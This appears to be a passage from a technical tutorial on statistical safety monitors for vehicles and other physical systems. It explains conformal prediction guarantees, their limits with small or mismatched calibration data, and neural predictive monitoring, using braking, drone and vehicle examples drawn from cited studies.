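With δ = 0.1, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 2.1 m. If the network predicts a stopping distance of 28.6 m from 20 m/s, the monitor adds 2.1 m to get 30.7 m. It raises an alarm for an obstacle at 30 m but not for one at 32 m. The worst-case calculation gave 33.3 m for this speed, so a monitor using that distance would have raised an alarm for both.

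The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If nothing distinguishes the new stop from the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors. The new error stays within the bound if its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general the probability is p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because p was rounded up. Ties can only increase this probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − δ by at most 1/(K + 1).

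The extra 1 in K + 1 counts the new case. With 20 calibration errors and a 90% target, the formula sets the bound at the 19th smallest error. Although 18 is 90% of 20, the new error would stay within the 18th smallest with probability only 18/21, or 85.7%.

The formula also requires a minimum number of examples. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition as K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which means at least 9 examples for δ = 0.1, 19 for 0.05 and 99 for 0.01. With fewer examples, the bound is infinite and the monitor has to raise an alarm every time.

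The proof does not require the predictor to be accurate. A network that predicts 30 m at every speed would also get a valid bound, but its errors at high speed would be so large that the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly.

A yes/no monitor can use the same procedure. The usual score is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The monitor then outputs a set that may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. This set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − δ.

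### What the proof takes for granted

The calibration errors and the new error must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors drawn independently from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. If the calibration stops were recorded on dry roads and the new stop is in the rain, the errors are not exchangeable, because the new one is more likely than the others to be the largest. Cairoli and colleagues point out that states sampled one after another from the same drive also fail the condition, because each depends on the one before.

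Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. Cairoli and colleagues let the user choose how to draw the states for training and calibration, for example evenly from the whole state space or in proportion to how often the system visits them. If a monitor is calibrated on evenly drawn states, its 95% coverage is an average over the whole state space. A car spends most of its time in a small part of that space, where coverage could be higher or lower than 95%.

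The predictor and the score must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. If the network had trained on the 19 stops, it might have memorised them, and its errors on them would be close to zero. Using the calibration data to choose between networks also breaks the guarantee. Suppose a team trains ten equally good networks with independent errors, calibrates each on the same 19 stops and keeps the one with the smallest bound. That bound is probably small because of luck, and its median coverage would be about 79%, not 90%. Recalibrating the chosen network on a second set, used only for that network, would restore the guarantee.

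The guarantee applies to a single new case. A monitor that makes ten predictions a second makes 600 in a minute, and with δ = 0.05 its errors may exceed the bound 30 times on average. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses a set of recorded trajectories to adapt the calibration to a monitor that is queried repeatedly. A simple way is to treat each run as one case and score it by its largest error. The bound then covers every prediction in a new run at once, but it is wider.

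In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) accept that failures in different test cases may be correlated. Each case on its own still has a low probability of failure, but a warning that fails in one car may be more likely to fail in others, for example in the same storm. They argue that the correlation matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. In two real driving datasets, they found no strong correlation between failures.

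### One calibration set, used many times

The 90% in the stopping example is an average over calibration sets as well as over new stops. Lindemann and colleagues make this point in their paper on STL monitors. An engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same bound for thousands of stops. If the 19 recorded stops happened to be easy ones, the bound is too small to cover 90% of the later stops.

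For continuous scores, the coverage that a calibration set delivers follows a known distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(K + 1 − m, m), where m is (K + 1)δ rounded down

A Beta distribution describes a random quantity between 0 and 1. This one has an average of 1 − m/(K + 1), which is always at least 1 − δ, and it becomes narrower as K grows. For δ = 0.1 it gives:

| Calibration examples | Range containing the coverage of 95% of calibration sets |
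|---|---|
| 19 | 74% to 99% |
| 200 | 86% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 5,680 | 89.2% to 90.8% |

With 19 calibration examples, 42% of calibration sets give coverage below the 90% target, and 8% give coverage below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets to describe how often such low coverage occurs. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

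Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90%. With only 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. The Beta distribution gives almost the same figure, 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. With 200 images, such shortfalls had practically disappeared. Kladny and colleagues object to the common claim that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. The claim is true of coverage averaged over calibration sets, but a hospital that calibrates once has only one set, and if that set is small its coverage may be well below the target.

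A stronger guarantee is available: with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of calibration set, coverage is at least 1 − δ. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes a simple way to get it, which is to replace the level 1 − δ in the algorithm with

1 − δ + √( ln(1/β) / (2K) )

For 200 examples, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this means using the 199th smallest score instead of the 181st. An exact calculation from the Beta distribution shows that the 188th is enough. With 5,680 examples, the simple formula raises the level from 90% to just 91.6%. With 19 examples, the level exceeds 100%, so the formula gives no finite bound.

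### Gusty flights

Suppose a drone makes 1,000 flights, 50 of them in gusty wind, and its monitor has 95% coverage. The monitor could be wrong on every gusty flight and right on all the others. This could easily happen, because if gusts cause the largest prediction errors and 5% of the calibration flights were gusty, the algorithm sets the bound between the errors of the calm flights and those of the gusty ones.

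The guarantee is therefore of marginal coverage, an average over all kinds of cases. Conditional coverage would mean coverage of at least 95% under any given conditions. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) states that no method can guarantee this. Without further assumptions, past flights under other conditions may provide no information about the error under today's exact wind, load and temperature. To look for patterns in the failures, Braun and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the input whether the bound will hold. If the classifier does better than a constant prediction of 95%, some kinds of input have worse coverage than others.

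The same problem occurs in real data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the overall guarantee held on a set of skin images, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The engineer sorts the calibration flights into calm and gusty, computes a bound for each group and uses the one that applies to the current flight. The rank argument then holds within each group. The drone needs a wind sensor or a forecast to identify which group the current flight belongs to.

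Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, tried this on a simulated research vehicle whose four wheels steer, drive and brake independently. They wanted to predict how far the vehicle would stray sideways from its planned path when some of its steering or drive was damaged. They simulated 33,300 runs by combining 222 stretches of road in Braunschweig with 15 manoeuvres and 10 levels of damage. They used 4,000 runs for calibration and 4,000 for testing, with a target coverage of 90%.

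With ordinary calibration, coverage was 90.8% overall, but 94.3% on gentler curves and 84.8% on sharper ones (those with a radius below about 333 m). Calibrating separately for each group gave 90.5% coverage on gentler curves and 90.8% on sharper ones. The prediction intervals became shorter on gentler curves and longer on sharper ones.

The gap between the two kinds of curve is more informative than the overall figures, because Reuter and colleagues selected predictors whose coverage on the test runs was within one percentage point of 90%. They found no guidance on how to choose a grouping, so they had to find one themselves. The best variable to group by is one that makes the errors more variable, which is not necessarily one with a large effect on the vehicle's path. Their results come only from simulation.

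Each group needs enough calibration data of its own. Two kinds of curve, three kinds of weather and four levels of damage make 24 groups. At δ = 0.05, each group needs at least 19 examples, or 456 in total. Having 200 examples in each group would require 4,800. Rare combinations may never reach the minimum. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this problem in predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Its corrections restored coverage for most high-risk patient groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases.

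### Failures that almost never happen

If one run in 1,000 ends in a crash, a monitor that always predicts "safe" is right 99.9% of the time. It misses every crash but still satisfies a conformal guarantee at δ = 0.05, or even 0.01. More data from ordinary operation would not expose the problem, because the 99.9% accuracy is real.

The guarantee has to apply to the unsafe runs on their own. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations may occur without an alarm. They calibrate on unsafe examples only. Suppose a predictor estimates how close the car will come to other traffic, and an engineer has 19 recorded runs in which the car came too close. At ε = 0.05, the monitor must raise an alarm whenever the predicted gap is no larger than the largest gap predicted in those 19 runs. A new unsafe run has at most a one-in-20 chance of having a larger predicted gap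 than all of them.

The method works with any predictor, but a poor one causes many false alarms. If the predictor had given a safe gap of 40 m in just one of the 19 unsafe runs, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every predicted gap up to 40 m. Luo and colleagues tested their method on driver warnings and robotic grasping, and report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their setups.

They also explain why the result looks impossible. With 30 unsafe examples, nobody can show with high confidence that a given warning system misses less than 5% of dangers, because a system that misses 5% still has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of catching all 30. The conformal guarantee is consistent with this because it holds on average over calibration sets. For a monitor calibrated on 30 unsafe examples at ε = 0.05, the Beta distribution gives the same 21% as the probability that it misses more than 5%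 of dangers.

Being 95% sure that a monitor's miss rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 unsafe examples. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a rule by Tong and colleagues that gives this kind of guarantee. The rule sorts the held-out scores of a single class and picks one as the threshold so that the error rate for that class is very likely to stay within a set limit.

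The lowest miss rate that one can enforce with N unsafe examples is 1/(N + 1), so ε = 0.05 requires 19 examples and ε = 0.01 requires 99. If one run in 1,000 ends in a crash, collecting 19 examples takes about 19,000 runs and collecting 99 takes about 99,000. Simulation makes this many runs practical, but simulated crashes may not be exchangeable with real ones. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrated a quadcopter's warning system on 25 unsafe runs. Its method could use all 25 for both training and calibration, which gives a limit of 3.8%. A standard classifier had only 10 left for calibration, which raises the limit to 9.1%. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) used 50 unsafe runs, for which the limit is about 2%.

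Some monitors, such as the robot monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), are calibrated only on successful runs. The guarantee then limits false alarms on new successful runs but not missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Successful runs are much easier to collect, which probably explains the choice, but a reader who sees "conformal guarantee" should check which error it covers.

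### The runs that a monitor passes

An operator mostly wants to know how likely a crash is when the monitor has raised no alarm, but the standard guarantee does not give that probability.

In the stopping example, the monitor passes a run if the predicted distance plus C is less than the gap. If the car then hits the obstacle, its stopping distance must have exceeded the bound, which happens with probability at most δ. So at most a fraction δ of all runs are both passed and unsafe. To get the risk among passed runs, one has to divide by the share of runs that the monitor passes:

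P(unsafe, given passed) ≤ δ / P(passed)

With δ = 0.05, up to 50 of 1,000 runs may be unsafe even though the monitor passed them. If the monitor passes 900 runs, up to 5.6% of those may be unsafe, but if it passes only 100, up to half may be. A cautious monitor that rarely passes a run can therefore have a weaker guarantee for the runs it does pass.

The guarantee can also be uninformative when unsafe runs are rare. If only one run in 1,000 is unsafe, then at most 0.1% of runs can be both passed and unsafe, even if the monitor passes everything, so guaranteeing a limit of 5% adds no information.

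One could choose a smaller δ. If 10% of runs pass, limiting the risk among them to 5% requires a δ of 0.005, which takes at least 199 calibration runs. But a smaller δ raises the bound, so fewer runs pass, and δ has to shrink again.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that controls the error rate among accepted cases. It tries a grid of thresholds and keeps those for which the calibration data rule out too high an error rate, with a correction for the number of thresholds tried. In their example, a classifier may wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary inputs, and for the inputs it accepts, its set of labels must contain the right one 90% of the time. Only accepted cases provide evidence about the error rate among them, so if a monitor passes 10% of runs, only about 100 of 1,000 calibration runs help to estimate it.

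### Other measures of uncertainty

A neural network classifier already produces numbers that look like probabilities. Its last layer gives each label a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If "safe" has a raw score of 4 and "unsafe" has 0, softmax gives "safe" 98.2%. Angelopoulos and Bates call this number a heuristic measure of uncertainty, because it reflects how the network separated its training examples. The network may have overfitted to them, so predictions given 98.2% may not be right 98.2% of the time.

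Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a number T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities best fit a held-out dataset. With T = 2, the 98.2% becomes 88.1%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the monitor makes the same mistakes with less confidence. A single T cannot correct a network that is overconfident in gusts and underconfident in calm air. The fit offers no guarantee for a limited amount of data. For a yes/no monitor with the usual score, temperature scaling does not change the conformal label sets, because it preserves the ranking of the scores.

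An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and its measure of uncertainty is how much their predictions differ. A related method randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much its predictions vary. With both methods, the differences are often larger for unfamiliar inputs. But five networks trained only on dry roads may all wrongly predict a stopping distance of about 28 m on a wet road.

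Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible predictors, and update it with the training data. A Bayesian neural network puts the distribution on the network's weights. If the prior and the assumed noise are right, the spread of the updated predictions measures the remaining uncertainty. For neural networks, the exact update is almost always too hard to compute, so the result also depends on an approximation. Cairoli and colleagues conclude that Bayesian uncertainty offers no guarantees by itself.

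A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions, with an assumption about how smoothly they vary. If the measurement noise is normally distributed, the distribution can be updated on the data exactly. The uncertainty is small near the training inputs and grows with distance from them. Once the smoothness and noise settings are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on the measured outputs. If stopping distance jumps when a wet road freezes, a process that assumes smooth variation with temperature can give narrow intervals at temperatures near the jump.

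If its assumptions are correct, a Bayesian interval gives the probability that the true value lies inside it for a particular input, given the data. Conformal prediction needs much weaker assumptions, but it guarantees coverage only on average across inputs.

A designer can combine the two approaches by dividing each calibration error by the uncertainty that an ensemble or Bayesian model estimated for that case, and using the ratio as the score. Suppose the bound on this ratio is 1.8. For a new stop, the monitor adds 0.9 m to the predicted distance if the ensemble's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and 3.6 m if the standard deviation is 2 m. The average guarantee holds even if the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are badly wrong. If they are roughly right, the margin is larger where errors tend to be larger, and coverage in hard conditions such as gusts should be closer to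 the target, though this isn't guaranteed.

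## Predictors trained for one safety requirement

An engineer can run a slow reachability tool on thousands of states beforehand and train a neural network to reproduce its results, so that the vehicle runs the network on board instead of the tool. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, and later work added conformal prediction to it.

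### A network in place of a checker

The method has four steps:

1. Sample many states of the system, leaving out those already in the unsafe set.
2. Label each one with an oracle: "dangerous" if the unsafe set is reachable within the horizon, and "safe" otherwise.
3. Train a network on the labelled states to output a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for dangerous states.
4. During operation, feed the current state into the network and raise an alarm if the output reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

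A car is braking from 20 m/s with an obstacle 32 m ahead, and the horizon is four seconds. The oracle searches for a brake strength between 6 and 8 m/s² that leads to a collision. At 6 m/s² the car needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the obstacle after 2.7 seconds, so the label is "dangerous". If this state is in the training set, the training algorithm adjusts the network to bring its output closer to 1. If it is in the test set, the label is used only to check the network. Suppose it is a test state and the network has learned a boundary slightly too close to the obstacle. The network outputs 0.35, which is below the threshold, resulting in a missed alarm.

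If a system's current state fully determines its future, the oracle can be an ordinary simulator. For other systems, Phan and colleagues used dReal, a solver that can prove that no run reaches the unsafe set, but can establish that some run does only up to a chosen precision. Their oracle therefore first tries to prove that the state is safe, and then that it is dangerous. They would have labelled the state dangerous if both proofs had failed, but this never happened.

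The training states were sampled in three ways. Uniform sampling draws every state with equal probability, but produces few dangerous examples if the unsafe set is small. Balanced sampling uses equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, and finds the dangerous ones by running the system backwards from the unsafe set. For instance, if a car braking at 6 m/s² reaches the obstacle at 8 m/s, then one second earlier it was 11 m away and moving at 14 m/s, so that earlier state must be dangerous. Dynamics-aware sampling simulates the system from its normal starting states and draws states in proportion to how often they occur.

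### Accuracy and missed alarms

Phan and colleagues tested the method on models of a nerve cell, an inverted pendulum, a quadcopter, a cruise controller, an engine's fuel control and a helicopter (29 variables). Their main networks had three hidden layers of ten neurons each. Training on 20,000 states took 2 to 19 seconds, and classifying a state took about one millisecond.

On the first four systems, these networks classified between 99.48% and 99.98% of 10,000 test states correctly. The other two systems needed more data, and increasing the training set from 20,000 to a million states raised accuracy from 98.49% to 99.92% for the helicopter and from 96.68% to 99.25% for the fuel control. On the helicopter, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest of 20,000 training states was right only 67% of the time, so the network does more than look up similar examples.

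The best networks for each system had missed-alarm rates between 0% and 0.33%. Phan and colleagues calculate these rates by dividing the number of missed alarms by the number of all test states, not just the dangerous ones. On a balanced test set, a reported rate of 0.12% means the network missed 0.24% of the dangerous states. If only 1% of the test states were dangerous, a reported rate of 0.33% would mean the network missed a third of the dangerous states. The pendulum network had no missed alarms in 10,000 test states, but the 99% confidence interval for its rate extends to 0.06%.

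Phan and colleagues also ran sequential tests, which draw new states until there is enough evidence to accept or reject a claim. The two claims were that a classifier's accuracy was at least 99.7% and that its missed-alarm rate was at most 0.2%. Only one of the six kinds of classifier, a network with smooth activation functions, passed both tests on all four of the easier systems. Each of its tests required between 2,300 and 5,800 states. The tests allow a margin of 0.1 percentage points on either side of the threshold, so a network with a true missed-alarm rate of 0.3% or more has at most a 1% chance of passing. Because half the sampled states were dangerous, a rate of 0.3% means missing 0.6% of the dangerous states.

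The simpler of two ways to reduce missed alarms is to lower the alarm threshold. For the nerve cell, a threshold of 0.32 cut the missed-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.05% and lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. The same threshold would also have raised an alarm for the braking car, where the predictor's output was 0.35. A threshold of 0.06 removed all missed alarms from the nerve cell's test set but lowered accuracy by 0.37 points.

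The other way is to search for missed alarms and retrain the network on them. Phan and colleagues searched for states where the network and the oracle disagree, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the most promising candidates. For three systems, five to ten rounds eliminated missed alarms in testing but slightly increased false alarms. For the fuel control, 150 rounds reduced the missed-alarm rate only from 0.33% to 0.15% and raised the false-alarm rate from 0.48% to 2.89%.

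The paper proves that this process eventually eliminates missed alarms with high probability. The proof assumes that the search always finds a missed alarm if one exists and that the retrained network correctly classifies every dangerous state in its training data. Neither assumption is easy to guarantee. In the fuel-control experiment, the search was still finding about 70 missed alarms per round.

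### Confidence and credibility

These error rates describe the network's performance over many states, so they do not help an operator decide whether to trust an individual prediction. Neural Predictive Monitoring (Bortolussi et al., 2019) computes two numbers for each prediction and rejects the prediction if either is too low.

Both come from conformal prediction. The nonconformity score is the usual one for yes/no monitors, one minus the likelihood of the label. For the car 32 m from the obstacle, the likelihood of "dangerous" is 0.35, so "dangerous" has a score of 0.65 and "safe" has a score of 0.35. The monitor compares each score with those of K calibration states and computes a p-value:

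p(label) = (number of calibration scores at least as large as this label's score + 1) / (K + 1)

A small p-value means that few calibration states fit their true labels as badly as this state fits the proposed label. Bortolussi and colleagues also break ties at random, which changes the p-value slightly.

Suppose that there are 999 calibration states, of which seven have scores of 0.35 or more and three have scores of 0.65 or more. The p-value is then 0.008 for "safe" and 0.004 for "dangerous". The two measures follow directly:

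- Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, here 0.8%.
- Confidence is one minus the p-value of the other label, here 99.6%.

For a car with a gap of 60 m, the network might give "safe" a likelihood of 0.999. If 599 calibration states score at least 0.001 and none scores 0.999 or higher, credibility is 60% and confidence is 99.9%.

The 32 m prediction is wrong despite its 99.6% confidence. An accurate network makes so few large errors on the calibration states that confidence is high almost everywhere. Credibility is much more sensitive and is low when even the predicted label fits unusually badly, which tends to happen near the boundary between safe and dangerous states.

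Bortolussi and colleagues describe confidence as a statistical guarantee that the predicted label is correct with probability "at most" the confidence. This cannot be right, because the car at 60 m is safe under every admissible brake strength, so the prediction is correct with probability 100%, which exceeds its confidence of 99.9%. Replacing "at most" with "at least" does not fix the statement, because the prediction at 32 m is wrong every time.

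For any level ε fixed in advance, conformal prediction guarantees that, over many cases, the true label has a p-value of ε or less at most a fraction ε of the time. When a yes/no prediction is wrong, the true label is the other one, and its p-value is one minus the confidence. So wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 1 − ε make up at most a fraction ε of all predictions. With ε = 0.01, at most 1% of predictions are both wrong and made with at least 99% confidence. This guarantee adds little for a very accurate network. The paper's networks were wrong on only 0.42% of states on average, so they would have met the 1% limit without any conformal calculation.

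### Learning when to reject a prediction

The monitor needs a minimum confidence and a minimum credibility, which Bortolussi and colleagues learn from the calibration set. They remove one calibration state at a time, compute its confidence and credibility from the rest, and record whether the network misclassified it. They then fit a linear support vector classifier to find the value that best separates the errors from the correct predictions. They do this separately for missed alarms and false alarms, which gives two thresholds for confidence and two for credibility. The monitor uses the stricter threshold of each pair and rejects a prediction that falls below either.

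The classifier has few errors to learn from. For the cruise controller, the network missed seven alarms per 10,000 test states, so one would expect only about four among its roughly 6,000 calibration states. The method gives errors more weight so that such a small group still influences the classifier. With four errors, the penalty for accepting one is about 1,500 times the penalty for rejecting a correct prediction. A user can raise this weight further for missed alarms, but the classifier will then reject more predictions.

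The paper claims that each threshold minimises the probability of wrongly accepting or rejecting a prediction. Its results for the nerve cell contradict this. On average, 41.8 of 10,000 predictions were wrong. The monitor rejected 568 predictions, including 41.6 of the wrong ones, so it wrongly rejected about 526. A monitor that never rejected anything would have made only 41.8 wrong decisions.

The claim also fails for the individual thresholds. The four thresholds rejected 568 predictions in total, so at least one of them rejected 142 or more. Since there were at most 24.6 prediction errors of either kind, that threshold made at least 117 wrong decisions. Never rejecting a prediction would have made at most 24.6.

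The proof sketch relies on a support vector classifier maximising the margin between two groups while penalising points on the wrong side. This differs from minimising the number of wrong decisions, and the extra weight on errors moves the thresholds further from that goal. The weighting is sensible, since a missed collision is much worse than an unnecessary rejection. But the thresholds are fitted to a small number of errors, and only tests on new states can show how well they work.

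### Retraining on uncertain states

A monitor that rejects one prediction in 20 would be hard to use if every rejection handed control to a fallback. To reduce the rejection rate, Bortolussi and colleagues use two-stage rounds of active learning, which means choosing the most informative new examples instead of random ones.

The first stage samples 100,000 states, uses the oracle to label those that the monitor rejects, and adds them to the calibration set. Most calibration scores of an accurate network are close to zero, so a tiny change in its output can change the credibility a lot. The added examples have larger scores, which reduces this sensitivity and makes the rejection rule more stable. The second stage uses the improved rule to pick the uncertain states from another 200,000, labels them with the oracle, and divides them between the training and calibration sets. The network and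 thresholds are then learned again. The helicopter needed larger samples at both stages.

The experiments covered five systems, with 10,000 test states each and results averaged over five runs. For comparison, Bortolussi and colleagues also retrained each network with the same number of randomly chosen states.

| System | Errors at first | Errors, random | Errors, active | Rejected at first | Rejected, random | Rejected, active |
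|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | 41.8 | 29.0 | 8.2 | 5.68% | 3.91% | 1.16% |
| Artificial pancreas | 51.2 | 42.8 | 10.8 | 6.23% | 5.94% | 1.02% |
| Helicopter | 82.0 | 58.2 | 22.8 | 9.88% | 7.21% | 2.74% |
| Water tanks | 18.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 5.97% | 4.43% | 0.70% |
| Cruise controller | 15.2 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 3.46% | 5.15% | 0.51% |

One round of active learning cut the number of errors by roughly three quarters and lowered rejection rates from 3.46–9.88% to 0.51–2.74%. Adding random examples instead helped much less and raised the cruise controller's rejection rate. A round of active learning took about ten minutes for the simplest systems and two and a quarter hours for the water tanks and the cruise controller, where the oracle is slower. During operation, deciding whether to reject a prediction takes 0.3 to 2 milliseconds.

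After retraining, the average number of wrong predictions in the combined 50,000 test states fell from 208.4 to 49.4, and the number of these that the monitors accepted fell from 2.0 to 1.4. But missed alarms made up only 0.2 of the accepted errors before retraining and all 1.4 afterwards, 1.2 of them for the helicopter. Over the five runs, this is a rise from one missed alarm to seven, too few to establish a trend. Still, it shows that a lower rejection rate and fewer errors overall do not guarantee fewer undetected dangers.

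Active learning also weakens the statistical argument, because a calibration set enriched with difficult states no longer resembles the states that the monitor will encounter. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that conformal prediction remains valid because they add states to the training and calibration sets in the same way, but this doesn't remove the mismatch. The mismatch probably makes the monitor more cautious, because more large calibration scores raise the p-values and make it less likely to rule out the true label. Recalibrating the final network on fresh states from the original distribution would restore the guarantee. The measured error rates don't depend on the guarantee, because they come from a separate test set.

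### Random dynamics

So far, a state has counted as dangerous if at least one admissible behaviour leads from it to the unsafe set. This standard is too strict for some random systems. For example, if gusts can have any strength, almost every state of a drone is dangerous, even though very strong gusts are extremely unlikely. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2023) instead predicts a range for the robustness of an STL requirement, the margin by which the system will satisfy or violate it.

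In the braking car example, the requirement is "never touch the obstacle" and every brake strength from 6 to 8 m/s² is equally likely. With an obstacle at 35 m, the car's stopping margin is between 2.2 and 9.7 m in 90% of cases, leaving out the 5% with the weakest brakes and the 5% with the strongest. The whole range is positive, so the monitor classifies the state as safe. With an obstacle at 30 m, the range is −2.8 to 4.7 m, which includes zero, so the state is risky. If the whole range were below zero, the state would be unsafe.

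The ends of these ranges are quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the margin falls below in 5% of cases. A network learns to predict it by training with a loss function that penalises an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The average loss is lowest when the prediction is too high in only one case out of 20. For the 95% quantile, the weights are reversed.

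The learned quantiles may be wrong, so Cairoli and two colleagues correct them with conformal prediction. The nonconformity score is the distance by which the actual margin falls outside the predicted range. If the margin falls inside, the score is minus its distance to the nearer end. For a predicted range of 2.6 to 9.5 m, a stop that leaves 2.2 m has a score of 0.4, and one that leaves 5 m has a score of −2.4. If the bound computed from the calibration scores is 0.3, the monitor widens the range to 2.3–9.8 m. A negative bound would narrow it. Because the network predicts both ends for each state, the range can be wide where the future is very uncertain and narrow elsewhere.

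They tested the method on simulations of an anaesthesia system, a heated tank with pumps that can fail, buildings with up to eight heated rooms, and networks of up to six genes. They aimed for 90% coverage and compared each predicted range with the true one, which they estimated from 500 simulated runs per test state. The predicted ranges were on average 34% wider than the true ones. The excess varied from 0.3% to 170% and was largest for one of the anaesthesia requirements. For that requirement, the monitor classified 83% of states correctly, labelled 14.5% risky although they were clearly safe or unsafe, and rated the remaining 2.5% safer than they were. Once trained, the network takes microseconds per prediction on a graphics processor.

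### Coverage for rare violations and individual states

In 2023, Cairoli and colleagues aimed to guarantee 90% coverage for every state, but their method guarantees it only on average over states. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025) address this in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* by trying two ways to get closer to a guarantee for every state.

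One option is to calibrate separately on runs that satisfy the requirement and runs that violate it. When failures are rare, this can make the predicted ranges very wide. In one experiment, three simulated agents had to avoid collisions, and the monitor predicted how long each verdict would remain unchanged. With ordinary calibration, all its verdicts were correct and its ranges were 0.12 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. With separate calibration, the average width grew to 2.03, more than the entire scale, and the monitor called every state risky. For one requirement in the four-gene network, the average width was infinite, presumably because the calibration set contained fewer than the nine violations that 90% coverage requires. Cairoli and colleagues suggest that such ranges are still useful as a warning that the data contain too few failures.

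The other way is to give more weight to calibration states that resemble the current one, so that the bound adapts to that state's neighbourhood. On the anaesthesia system, this reduced the average width from 0.32 to 0.24, compared with a true width of 0.19. But it requires more computation during operation, because the monitor must compute a new bound for every state.

Better-adapted ranges do not necessarily produce better verdicts. For the first room of the eight-room building, local calibration barely changed coverage (90.5% instead of 90.6%), but the share of states that the monitor wrongly classified as safe rose from 0% to 12.75%. Many states in these experiments have a true range that ends very close to zero, so a tiny change in the predicted range can turn "risky" into "safe". The conformal guarantee does not directly limit how often the verdict is wrong, only how often the margin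 falls outside the range.

The 2025 experiments may also meet their coverage target less precisely than calculated. For the larger systems, Cairoli and colleagues calculate that a calibration set of 200,000 runs should give coverage between 89.8% and 90.2%. But in the eight-room building these runs start from only 4,000 different states, with 50 runs from each, and runs from the same state are not independent evidence about new states. Measured coverage for the eight rooms ranged from 88.5% to 99.4%. The shared starting states could explain the lowest figure but can hardly explain the highest, which suggests that the calibration and test data differed in some other way.

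### Combining two monitors

A monitor trained for one requirement cannot check another, but two monitors can sometimes be combined. Suppose one monitor predicts the margin by which room A stays warm enough, and another does the same for room B. The margin for "both rooms stay warm enough" is the smaller of the two. Cairoli and colleagues propose two ways to predict it.

The first merges the two calibrated ranges. Both versions of the paper claim that if each range has 90% coverage, so does the merged one. The proof in the 2025 version equates "the smaller margin is inside the merged range" with the weaker condition "at least one of the margins is inside". If both monitors predict the same range, and each room's margin falls below it on a different 10% of days, the smaller margin is outside the merged range on 20% of days. The correct guarantee is therefore only 80%. In the experiments, merged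 ranges usually covered more than 90% of runs.

The second way takes the smaller lower end and the smaller upper end of the two ranges, then recalibrates the result on runs for which both margins are known. This keeps the 90% guarantee and requires no new training. In the 2023 experiments, its ranges were on average 10% wider than the true ones, compared with 19% for merged ranges. In the eight-room building, the recalibrated monitor for rooms 1 and 3 wrongly classified 31.6% of states as safe, even though its coverage was 90.3%. Neither way applies to temporal operators, so neither can combine monitors for "the tank is full" and "the pump is off" into one for "the pump stays off until the tank is full".

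### Oracles, state distributions and new requirements

All these monitors learn from labels produced by an oracle or simulator. If the model used for labelling assumes the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² and the real ones deliver 5, the network will learn the wrong boundary. Conformal prediction will not reveal the problem because the calibration labels contain the same mistake. Oracles can also be inconclusive, for example when an over-approximation of the reachable set touches the unsafe set. In their tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues treat such results as dangerous, so the network learns the oracle's false alarms. An advantage of the method is that the oracle can be slow, because it runs only before deployment, and can treat the system as a black box.

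The designer also chooses the distribution of states, which may not match how the system is used. Bortolussi and colleagues, for instance, drew the water levels of their tanks uniformly from the safe interval. Dynamics-aware sampling is meant to reduce this mismatch, and when Phan and colleagues tested their networks on states drawn in this way, accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 100%. The error rate for the cruise controller still rose from 0.05% on uniform states to 0.86% on dynamics-aware ones, even though half of the network's new training data came from the dynamics-aware distribution. Simulated visits are also only as realistic as the model and starting states used to generate them.

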